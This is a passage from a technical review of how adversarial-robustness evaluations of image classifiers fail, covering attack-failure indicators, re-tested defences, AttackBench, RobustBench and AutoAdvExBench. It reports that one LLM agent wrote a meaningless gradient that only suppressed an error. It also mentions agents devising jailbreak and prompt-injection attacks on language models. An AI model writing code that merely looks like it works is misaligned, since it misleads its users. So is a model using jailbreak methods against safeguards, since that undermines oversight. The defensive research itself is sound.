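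### The attack as an optimisation problem

Developers did not always run such checks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that other researchers later found that 13 defences published after detailed testing guidelines appeared were less robust than first reported. Their paper, partly funded by TESTABLE and published at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, turns this kind of advice into checks that a program can run.

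They begin by writing the attack as an optimisation problem:

minimise L(x + δ, yₜ; θ) over δ,

subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Here *x* is the original photo, with its *d* brightness values scaled between 0 and 1, and *δ* is the change to it. The model's parameters are *θ*, and *yₜ* is the wrong label the attacker wants, such as "toy" for a pistol. The first constraint limits the size of the change to *ε*. The second keeps every brightness value within the valid range for a photo.

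This version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, here "toy", instead of raising the loss for the correct label as the Fast Gradient Sign Method does. A suitable loss is the model's highest raw score among the other labels minus its score for "toy". This loss is positive while another label scores highest and becomes negative once "toy" does.

Most gradient-based attacks follow the same procedure:

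1. Choose a starting point, which may be the original photo or a slightly randomised copy.
2. If the model's gradient is unusable, choose a surrogate model that approximates it.
3. Set the change *δ* to zero.
4. Compute the gradient and take a step of size *α* against it: δ ← δ − α∇L.
5. Cut *δ* back wherever it breaks one of the two constraints.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for *n* rounds.
7. Return the best change found in any round.

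The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), in which "projection" refers to the cutting back in step 5. An error at any of these points can make a weak classifier look strong.

### Six failures and their indicators

Pintor and colleagues identify six such failures. For each, they suggest a fix and give an indicator, a measurement that a program can make before, during or after the attack.

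| Indicator | Cause of the failure | When the indicator triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | A step has no usable slope, or the arithmetic loses precision | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the slope with BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Randomness or a jagged loss makes the gradient a poor guide | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, among almost identical images | Average over many draws with EOT |
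| Silent success | The tool returns its last attempt instead of its best | The last attempt fails but an earlier one worked | Keep and return the best attempt |
| Incomplete optimisation | The attack takes too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | The last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total fall in the loss | Increase the number or size of the steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack ignores part of the defence | The altered image fools the surrogate but not the defended model | Use a loss that covers every part of the defence |
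| Unconstrained attack failure | The search gets stuck, for example where the loss is flat | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image can always succeed, because it could turn the pistol photo into a photo of a toy. If an attack tool still fails without that limit, its search is faulty.

The indicator for unstable predictions compares the loss *L₀* at an image with the losses *L₁* to *Lₛ* at *s* random neighbours very close to it:

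V(x) = min( (1/s) Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 ).

Suppose the loss at a photo is 2.0 and four neighbours have losses of 1.5, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.8. They differ from 2.0 by 25%, 30%, 5% and 10%, so the average variability is 17.5%. This is above the 10% threshold, so the tester should average the gradient over many draws before trusting it. Pintor and colleagues use 100 neighbours within a distance of 0.001, where the loss of a well-behaved classifier should hardly change.

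Two defences with noisy losses averaged 41% and 100% on this measure, while the seven other models in the study stayed at about 3% or less. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups. However, Pintor and colleagues chose the threshold on the same models they used to demonstrate it, so a defence with a moderately noisy loss could still go undetected.

For incomplete optimisation, they record L̂⁽ⁱ⁾, the lowest loss found up to step *i*, and calculate how much of the total improvement came in the last *k* of the *n* steps:

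D(x) = |L̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − L̂⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾| / (maxᵢ L̂⁽ⁱ⁾ − minᵢ L̂⁽ⁱ⁾).

They set *k* to 10 and the threshold to 1%. If the lowest loss was 5.0 at the start of a 50-step attack, 4.0 after 40 steps and 3.9 at the end, the last ten steps account for 0.1 of a total fall of 1.1, or about 9%. The attack was still making progress when it stopped, so it needs more steps. A ten-step attack that makes any progress will always trigger this indicator, because the last ten steps are the whole run and D equals 100%.

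The order of the checks saves computing time. The tester first checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten images, because a failure there would make a full attack pointless. After fixing any problem, the tester runs the attack on all the images, checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack where needed. If the attack still fails and no other indicator has triggered, the tester removes the size limit for ten images and checks for unconstrained attack failure.

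### Tools that returned the last result instead of the best

Silent success was a new finding that came from a bug in widely used software. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's label for a pistol photo from "weapon" to "toy" at step 31, but later steps overshoot and the label is "weapon" again at step 50. A tool that returns only the final photo reports a failure, and the tester wrongly counts the attack as one the classifier withstood.

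Pintor and colleagues found this behaviour in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Torchattacks. AutoAttack, a popular bundle of four attacks, had a related problem, because it returned the original image when it found no adversarial example. This spoils any test that creates images on a surrogate model and then tries them on the defended model.

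In the original test of a defence called k-winners-take-all, the tool found a working alteration for 23% of the images but discarded it. Those images made up about a third of the 67% that the classifier appeared to withstand.

Results that developers obtained with the affected versions, such as CleverHans 4.0.0 and ART 1.11.0, may therefore be too favourable, and fixing the library does not change figures already published. Testers also cannot assume that every library will be fixed. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that an open-source robustness tool has only a 30% chance of still being active after five years. Testers can avoid waiting for a new release by writing a short wrapper around the attack that keeps track of the best image at every step and returns it at the end.

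### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven published defences on 100 images each, recorded which indicators triggered, and then applied the matching fixes.

| Defence | How it works | Indicators triggered by the original test | Original robust accuracy | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Trains the model to give extremely confident outputs | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure | 95% | 1% |
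| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Randomly transforms each image | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines several networks trained to differ | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 48% | 0% |
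| JPEG compression | Compresses each image first | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | Detects images near which the model's decision changes suspiciously | Incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unconstrained attack failure | 77% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Adds a "reject" class for suspicious images | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 75% | 3% |

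Some errors were very simple. The original evaluation of the ensemble used ten steps of PGD, and increasing this to a hundred reduced its robust accuracy from 48% to zero.

Attacks on defensive distillation failed for a numerical reason. Classifiers usually convert their raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is the model's probability for that label minus the correct value, which is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. If the model is so confident in the true label that the computer stores its probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, every slope is zero, and a gradient-based attack has no direction in which to change the image. When Pintor and colleagues computed the loss from the raw scores instead, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%.

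JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so a direct attack left robust accuracy at 85%. The original developers then attacked the model without the compression step and tested the resulting images on the full defence, which gave the 74%. For 78% of the images, the undefended model misclassified the altered version but the defended model did not. Pintor and colleagues approximated the gradient of the compression step with BPDA and used an attack that seeks high-confidence misclassifications. They had also added a second defence, a layer that produces misleading gradients, so the drop to 1% applies to the two defences combined.

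The last two rows are attack detectors. The original testers of both had multiplied the raw gradient by the step size, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. Standard PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so its steps are always full size. With deep neural rejection, the attack also had to avoid getting trapped in the "reject" class. For "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", Pintor and colleagues tested only one of the defence's several detectors, so the 1% figure does not describe the whole system.

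The paper's text disagrees with its results table in a few places, and the figures here follow the table. The figure for JPEG compression is 0.01% in the text but 0.01, or 1%, in the table. The test used 100 images, so each image counts for one percentage point and a result of 0.01% is impossible. The text also lists transfer failure as the ensemble's problem, but the table lists incomplete optimisation, which a ten-step attack would trigger.

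The sample of 100 images is small but large enough for the main conclusion. A measured 9% could easily reflect a true value anywhere from 5% to 16%, which is still far below 67%. How the defences were chosen matters more. Pintor and colleagues picked most of them because other researchers had already shown that the defences' original tests were wrong, so these cases show only that the indicators recover known errors. Deep neural rejection is better evidence because nobody had previously found it vulnerable.

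For comparison, they also ran tests that they considered sound. Under attack, an undefended network's accuracy fell to 0% and an adversarially trained network kept 48% accuracy. Neither test triggered an indicator. Outside image classification, attacks on a linear detector of Android malware and on a model that recognises four spoken words also triggered none, but an attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, triggered three. The four tests that triggered no indicators are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms.

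A better automatic attack would have caught only some of the errors. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, with two different losses. Against defensive distillation, the usual logarithmic loss left robust accuracy at 99%, while a loss based on ratios of raw scores reduced it to 0%. Against "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", robust accuracy was 3% with the logarithmic loss and 68% with the ratio loss. A tester who used the same loss for every model would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of these two defences.

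### Where the indicators stop helping

The classifier may still be easy to fool even if none of the six indicators triggers. Pintor and colleagues compare this to ordinary software testing, where passing every test shows only that certain known problems are absent. A stronger attack could still lower the robust accuracy, as could correcting a kind of attack failure that the indicators don't detect.

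Two of the fixes are also hard to automate. A program can detect that an attack ignores part of a defence, but a person has to work out a loss that covers that part. A person also has to find a loss that avoids the places where a search gets stuck. After all the fixes to the k-winners-take-all test, the attack was still incomplete on 6% of the images, and it failed on two images out of ten even with no limit on the size of the change to the image. The defence's true robust accuracy is therefore probably below 9%.

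A triggered indicator does not show how wrong the result is. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD on six more recent defences, most of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On all six, the attack failed on some images even with no limit on how much it could change them, and they concluded that the robustness figures, between 47% and 90%, were unreliable. But they did not produce a stronger attack on any of the six. The flawed search might have inflated the figures a lot, or it might get stuck only on changes much larger than the limit used for the reported figures, which would then be nearly right.

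RobustBench has since added an automatic check that flags a model when a black-box attack beats the gradient-based ones, which is one of the 2018 warning signs. The check only works if the black-box attack is good enough to succeed, and such attacks need a lot of computation.

### Planting a weakness to test the attack

Another approach is to test the attack by planting a fault it should find, as TESTABLE did with PHP scanners. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) modifies the defended classifier so that every test image has an adversarial example within the allowed distance, then runs the original attack on it. The attack passes if it finds at least 95% of the planted examples. One published attack found 4%. After its testers froze some layers that should not have been changing and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, it found all of them. Some weak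 attacks still passed, so this test can also give false reassurance.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used it on a newer defence, which combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with the outputs of several layers of the network. The original attack found only 60% of the planted examples. Under AutoAttack, the defence had a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages:

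| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 62% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54% |
| Also replacing the defence's voting rule with a simple average during the search | 33% |
| Also averaging the gradient over random draws | 28% |
| Also more averaging, tuned steps and a different loss | 11% |

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figure fell from 48% to 14%. None of the techniques was new. Replacing the voting rule removes part of the defence from the search, which was the mistake in the original test of JPEG compression. Here it helped, because images that fooled the simplified model usually fooled the full one too. To find out whether they do, a tester has to try the images on the full defence, as the indicator for transfer failure requires.

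Zhang and colleagues also made a mistake. In the first version of their report, each stage of a multi-stage attack measured the size limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The changes could therefore grow to ten times the allowed size, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. None of the six indicators would have caught it, because they detect only attacks that fail when they should succeed. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

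### The same failures in later work

Attacks can fail for the wrong reason even on a classifier with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the models became extremely confident. For two of the networks, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of the attack on all 500 filled-in bubbles tested, as happens with defensive distillation. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so with two labels, the less likely label's probability becomes exactly zero once the raw scores differ by about 104. Some attacks failed even with no limit on the size of the change to the image. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by using a loss based on the raw scores.

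Such an error could change the result of an election. In the study's example, a candidate leads by 2 percentage points, 12% of voters leave the race blank, and somebody has tampered with the printing so that an empty bubble sometimes reads as a vote for the other candidate. If this works on 10% of ballots, and 30% of the voters whose ballots then show two votes submit them anyway, the leading candidate loses by half a point. That attack success rate corresponds to a robust accuracy of 90%, which would look excellent in most papers on image classifiers. The models in the study are not the ones in real counting machines, and printing and scanning weakened the attacks considerably.

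*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) describes a case of vanishing gradients. These classifiers run an optimisation loop to fit a small network to each image, then classify that network's parameters. The gradient fades as the attack tool traces it back through the loop. When the attack used BPDA, which replaces the faded gradient with an approximation, accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 9% in one setting. Given this result, the paper's description of such classifiers as inherently robust to gradient-based white-box attacks is too generous.

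Some researchers have adopted the six indicators. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) uses them to check its PGD results and also runs AutoAttack, which is sensible because the indicators and AutoAttack can each miss a failure. Others still use the 2018 warning signs. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks all five and reports that its defence passes, partly because accuracy drops sharply, in some settings to 0%, as the allowed change grows.

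*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) adds finer measurements by recording the size of each gradient in an attack and how closely its direction matches the next gradient's. These let a tester distinguish an attack that keeps changing direction from one whose gradient has almost disappeared, which needs a different fix.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a tool that checks for misleading gradients before running any computationally heavy attack. Of the problems it flagged, 92% were real. That figure does not account for the problems it missed, which are more dangerous for a tester. Talluri also concludes from a literature review that no single procedure yet covers all of fixed models, random defences, models that combine text and images, and agents.

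Privacy defences can mislead testers in the same way. In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct images from a model's training data, often by following gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that developers had built defences that change those gradients but kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings. With simple adaptive changes, the attacks recovered substantially more of the private information.

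## Two benchmarks of the testers: attack libraries and AI agents

Indicators of attack failure can show that a particular attack went wrong, but not which of the many available attacks an engineer should start with.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks by running them on the same nine classifiers under the same conditions and ranking them with a new score.

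### The same number of queries for every attack

Published comparisons of attacks are hard to use because attack developers choose their own target models, settings and computing time. An attack that runs ten times as long may look better for that reason alone. Limiting the number of steps doesn't solve this, because some attacks query the model several times per step.

AttackBench counts queries instead. A query is one pass through the classifier, either forward to compute its output or backward to compute a gradient. Each attack gets 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. The benchmark wraps the classifier in code that counts the passes, so nobody has to edit the attack. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which lets the attack keep running without crashing but stops its progress. The wrapper also saves the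 smallest successful change, so the attack gets credit for it even if it later discards it.

Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Others, such as PGD, need a size limit in advance and search only within it. To compare the two kinds, AttackBench runs each fixed-limit attack with up to ten different limits per image. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one limit that is too small and one that is large enough, then uses the remaining runs to narrow the gap. All the runs share the 2,000 queries.

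### From a robustness curve to an optimality score

For each image, the attack's result is a distance, which is the size of the smallest change with which it fooled the classifier. The robust accuracy *ρ(ε)* is the share of images that need a change larger than *ε*. Plotting *ρ(ε)* against *ε* gives a robustness curve, which starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy *ρ(0)* and falls towards zero. The curve falls faster when the attack is stronger.

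Nobody knows the true smallest change for each image, so AttackBench estimates it by taking the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. The curve drawn from these distances is the lower envelope, which never lies above the curve of any single attack. It represents an imaginary best attack *a\**. If *ε₀* is the limit at which the envelope reaches zero, the area under the curve of an attack *a* is

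AUSECₐ = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀,

and the local optimality of that attack is

ξₐ = [ρ(0) · ε₀ − AUSECₐ] / [ρ(0) · ε₀ − AUSECₐ\*].

The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area that would remain if the attack never fooled the classifier within *ε₀*. Local optimality is therefore the reduction in area that the attack achieved, divided by the reduction that all the attacks achieved together. (The paper prints ρ(ε₀) in this formula, but its explanation describes the ordinary accuracy, which is ρ(0).)

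Suppose the marketplace runs two tools on four photos that its classifier labels correctly. The table gives the smallest change each tool found, measured as the largest shift in any brightness value.

| Photo | Tool A | Tool B | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Here *ε₀* is 8. Because the classifier labels all four original photos correctly, the area under each curve equals the average distance, with anything above 8 counted as 8. The areas are 4.5 for tool A, 6 for tool B and 4 for the envelope. Tool A's local optimality is (8 − 4.5) / (8 − 4), or 87.5%, and tool B's is (8 − 6) / (8 − 4), or 50%. At a limit of 4 brightness levels, tool A would report a robust accuracy of 50% and tool B 75%. Tool B is still worth running because it found a smaller change to photo 2 than tool A did.

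An attack may work well on one classifier and fail on another, so AttackBench also averages its local scores across all the classifiers to get its global optimality. If tool B scored 50% on the marketplace's classifier and 90% on a second one, its global optimality would be 70%.

### The same attack in different libraries

The 102 implementations came from six public libraries and from the attack developers' own code. Cinà and colleagues tested them on five classifiers for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a set of larger photos. They used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photos. To save time, they excluded some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 from the ImageNet runs. The paper gives 815 experiments in total, but its breakdown adds up to 650.

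The rankings depend on how the tester measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, as in the marketplace example. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ₂ norm is their straight-line length, and the ℓ₀ norm counts how many numbers changed. No attack reached 100% under any of these measures, so even the best attack missed some small changes that another attack found.

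The most striking result is for AutoPGD (APGD). Under the ℓ₁ norm on CIFAR-10, the original code had a global optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) had 26%. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points and the original code starts from one. The extra starts use up queries on limits that are larger than necessary, so the attack runs out of queries before trying smaller ones. If every start ran in full, two of the ten limits would use up the whole query budget.

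So the 26% reflects a default setting under a fixed budget. It doesn't mean ART's version of the attack is wrong, and the attack would probably do much better with a single start or more queries. The gap was smaller under the more common ℓ∞ norm, at 97.5% against 77.5%. But engineers who call a library function usually keep its default settings, and a weak attack result caused by those settings looks the same as a strong defence.

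Using the developers' original code does not guarantee a strong attack either. On ImageNet, the original APGD had a global optimality of 39.1% under the ℓ∞ norm and 36.2% under the ℓ₂ norm, while the version in the AdvLib library reached 97% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two versions use different losses by default.

Such a gap can distort a claim of robustness, as the four photos show. The smallest known changes that fool the classifier average 4 brightness levels. A tool with an optimality of 90.9% would put the average at 8 − 0.909 × 4, or about 4.4 levels, while a tool with 26% would put it at about 7.0. By switching from the first tool to the second, the engineers would make the same classifier seem about 60% harder to fool. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that a certificate of robustness could be invalid for the same reason.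 They mention the EU's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems.

The benchmark also exposed plain programming errors. For instance, one library's version of DeepFool crashed when an image's label equalled the number of classes. The APGD results are more dangerous for a tester than a visible crash because the attack runs to the end and returns a plausible number.

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks, like standard PGD, set the length of each step independently of the size of the gradient, and none of those in first place uses a fixed step size. The highest-scoring attack can also be slow. Under the ℓ₁ norm on ImageNet, APGD scored 98%, compared with 97.3% for an attack called PDPGD, but took about three times as long.

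### A good score in a weak field

Optimality is relative to the attacks in the benchmark. If they all fail on the same obstacle, the lower envelope will be too high and a poor attack can score close to 100%. This could have happened with one of the five CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose k-winners-take-all defence makes gradients unreliable, because AttackBench contained only attacks that follow gradients. The leading ℓ₀ attack had a local optimality of 96.7% on this classifier, so it nearly matched the best result in the pool, but that result may not have been close to the true minimum.

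A tester can therefore use the ranking to choose an attack for a classifier with ordinary gradients. The marketplace's classifier would fall outside that group because of its rounding step, so the engineers would have to approximate that step before the ranking became useful.

### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, excludes models that are hard to test. Each of its three entry conditions removes an obstacle to automated testing (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

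The classifier's gradients with respect to its input must generally be non-zero. This excludes models that round their inputs. A tester could attack such a model without gradients, but those attacks are usually weaker. The tester could instead approximate the rounding step with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), but this is hard to standardise because the right approximation depends on the defence.

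The classifier must also give the same output every time it receives the same image. Averaging gradients over many random draws often works against a random defence, but not always. The meaning of robust accuracy also becomes unclear if a model labels the same photo "weapon" on one run and "toy" on the next.

Finally, the classifier is not allowed to run an optimisation loop when it processes an image. Tracing a gradient back through such a loop is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and testers usually have to design a loss by hand for each defence of this kind.

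AutoAttack tests every model that meets the conditions by running four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of APGD, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on ratios of raw scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth is the black-box Square Attack. Each later attack runs only on images for which the earlier ones failed. For CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 under the ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so the developer of a defence cannot weaken the test by choosing too few steps.

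With these rules, a reader can compare more than 120 results from the same test. The test also seems accurate for the models it admits. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the paper had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, and the lowest figure from any other evaluation was 66.56%. This close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second figure came from the defence's own developers, who had added one more general-purpose attack. An outsider with an attack designed for that model might have lowered the accuracy further, and Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to try.

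The leaderboard contains no information about the defences its rules exclude, so a model's absence is not evidence that it is weak. In terms of the PHP catalogue, this is like ranking scanners and websites using only programs without tarpits. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them once reliable standard tests exist. They argue that most excluded defences hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust, but note that randomness can sometimes improve robustness.

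The marketplace could submit its classifier without the rounding step, but the result would apply to the model alone, while a seller attacks the model and the upload code together.

### What a single size limit hides

RobustBench also ranks models at one size limit, even though two robustness curves can cross. To measure how much this matters, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 defences with AutoAttack at ten limits in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Under the ℓ₂ norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the limit changed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two. However, only one pair of defences in the ℓ∞ tests swapped places above the standard limit, so the usual ranking there changes less when the limit is raised than when it is lowered.

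The choice of norm also made a large difference. One model ranked first of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences under the ℓ∞ norm, which its developers had trained it for, but 16th under the ℓ₂ norm. If the marketplace tested only for slight changes to every pixel, it would learn little about a seller who changes a few pixels a lot.

Scionis and colleagues also used AttackBench's optimality score to build groups of attacks that work well together. Their procedure repeatedly adds an attack or gives an attack more queries, whichever improves the score most per query. They chose the groups on 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per image, the groups matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 defences under the ℓ₁ norm, 12 under the ℓ₂ norm and 10 under the ℓ∞ norm.

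Many of these differences are less than one percentage point. AutoAttack doesn't produce a full curve, so Scionis and colleagues drew straight lines between its results at ten limits, and some of the smallest differences may come from that approximation. At the standard limits, the results were mixed. For one ImageNet model under the ℓ₂ norm, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new group. Under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack remained stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

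More queries can only lower the measured robustness, so a tester can save time by stopping early if a new defence already looks worse than the old one after 4,000 queries at every size limit. But the groups contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues state that these attacks don't faithfully test defences with misleading gradients or non-differentiable parts. RobustBench excluded such models six years earlier, and this newer benchmark still has no reliable standard test for them.

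### Asking AI agents to write the attack

A defence that the standard tests don't cover needs an adaptive attack, which an expert usually has to write after reading the defence's code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language-model agent can do this work. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and must return altered versions. It can write and run programs, look at the results and try again.

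The benchmark contains 75 defences, 24 of which come from a Google course on testing robustness. These are published defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The paper compares them to "capture the flag" puzzles, which security professionals solve for practice. The other 51 are implementations from real research projects.

To find the research code, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They got the code for only 46 of these to run, mostly because the rest depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. Some of the 46 described several defences or had more than one implementation, which brought the total to 51. The benchmark therefore leaves out the code that was hardest to run, so the average published defence is probably harder to test than the ones in it.

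Scoring is simple because the program can run the defended classifier on the returned images, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. A success on this benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, though, because Carlini and colleagues may have simplified some defences or used poor settings for them.

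General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then divided the task into four stages that follow the steps a human expert would take. The table shows the number of research defences, out of 51, for which two versions of Anthropic's Claude completed each stage.

| Stage | What the agent has to do | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Run the defended classifier on an image and obtain a probability for each class | 15 | 31 |
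| Gradients | Make every step of that calculation differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | Use the Fast Gradient Sign Method to check that the gradient is useful | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack | Extend this to an attack such as PGD | 6 | 11 |

Success at the first three stages is partly subjective, but the last row uses the benchmark's objective criterion. A full run over all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor. The cost ranged from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, which broke only three of the research defences.

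### Why real research code was harder

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences (75%) but only 13% of the research defences. The text gives the research result as six out of 51, which is closer to 12%, and a figure caption gives nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the research defences (11 of 51) but fewer of the course defences (13 of 24).

Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures happened before it attacked anything. It couldn't produce a working forward pass for 20 of the 51 research defences. Many defences alter the image with complicated ordinary Python code, which the agent struggled to rewrite as array operations that machine-learning libraries can differentiate. With some randomised defences, whose output changes on every run, the agent used an exact match with the original's output as its test oracle and so rejected correct versions.

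At the next stage, the agent failed on nine more defences, almost always because they contained a non-differentiable step with no obvious smooth replacement. Some of its replacements were useless. For example, one custom gradient returned the sum of the image's pixel values. This removed the error message, but the direction it gave was unrelated to fooling the classifier, and the one-step attack failed.

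For two defences, the agent completed the one-step attack but not the many-step one, because the gradients were misleading and following them for many steps didn't lead to a successful change. The agent never found the correct fix in such cases, although Athalye and colleagues had described suitable techniques in 2018. Giving it the paper that described the defence didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, so a lack of knowledge about the defence was apparently not the bottleneck.

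Old software also hindered the agents. Sixteen of the defences used version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors, so these failures don't measure how strong those defences are. A person who knew the old library might have broken some of them quickly.

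The obstacles therefore fall into two groups. Randomness and missing or misleading gradients also defeat conventional attack tools, while untidy code and outdated libraries mainly affect a tester who has to understand and modify the program. The course defences contain the first group but little of the second, so the second is a likely explanation for much of the gap. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two sets don't contain the same defences. A stricter experiment would give the agents a tidy and an untidy version of each defence.

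### The ICML version and newer models

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented an updated *AutoAdvExBench* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. Their best ensemble of several agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research defences. If the two sets had stayed the same size, that would be about 21 of 24 and 19 of 51.

The best comparable single-agent results are 21% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March and 30% for Claude Opus 4 in July. The 13% and 37% figures shouldn't be compared to measure progress, because the 13% is for a single agent that wasn't the best on research code in March, while the 37% is for a combination.

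Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defences, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 75%, but it broke more than twice as many of the research defences as Sonnet did. Scores on the course defences are therefore a poor guide to performance on research code. Similarly, the small, clean examples in a catalogue of testability patterns can show whether a tool handles a particular obstacle, but two tools with similar scores on them may perform very differently on a real program.

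AutoAdvExBench appears to have no published scores for models released in 2026. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% figure therefore reflects mid-2025 and is probably far too low for current agents.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed new white-box attacks on language models by repeatedly changing an attack and measuring the result. The new attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agents had a score to improve and a model whose gradients they could use, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents would cope with a defence whose code barely runs.

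AutoAdvExBench would be easy to rerun, since its code is public, but the new results would be harder to interpret. Some of its defences already had published attacks in 2025, and newer models may also have trained on the public logs of successful runs. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that such material mattered for the 2025 models, since agents given a published attack on the defence did not do much better. A stronger agent could make better use of it, so a fair test would need defences that appeared after the agent's training data ended.

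## Machine-learning components inside web applications

An attack on an image classifier can change almost any number in the input, because any list of brightness values within the allowed range is a valid image. But a database query may not run if a few of its characters are changed, and a web page may not show its login form if part of its code is removed. The application also usually converts queries and pages into a short list of numbers before they reach the model. To change those numbers, an attacker has to find a working query or page that produces the new ones.

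### Changes that work only on paper

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model works with. A feature mapping *φ* turns an object *z* into its features *x* = *φ*(*z*). An attack in the feature space looks for a change *δ* such that the model misclassifies *x* + *δ*. To use this change, the attacker needs a real object whose features are *x* + *δ*, and such an object may not exist.

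Suppose a detector of fraudulent web pages uses two features: the number of links on a page and whether the page has any links. A gradient-based attack might change the second feature to "no" and leave the first at 12. The detector's measured accuracy would fall, but no real page could have both values.

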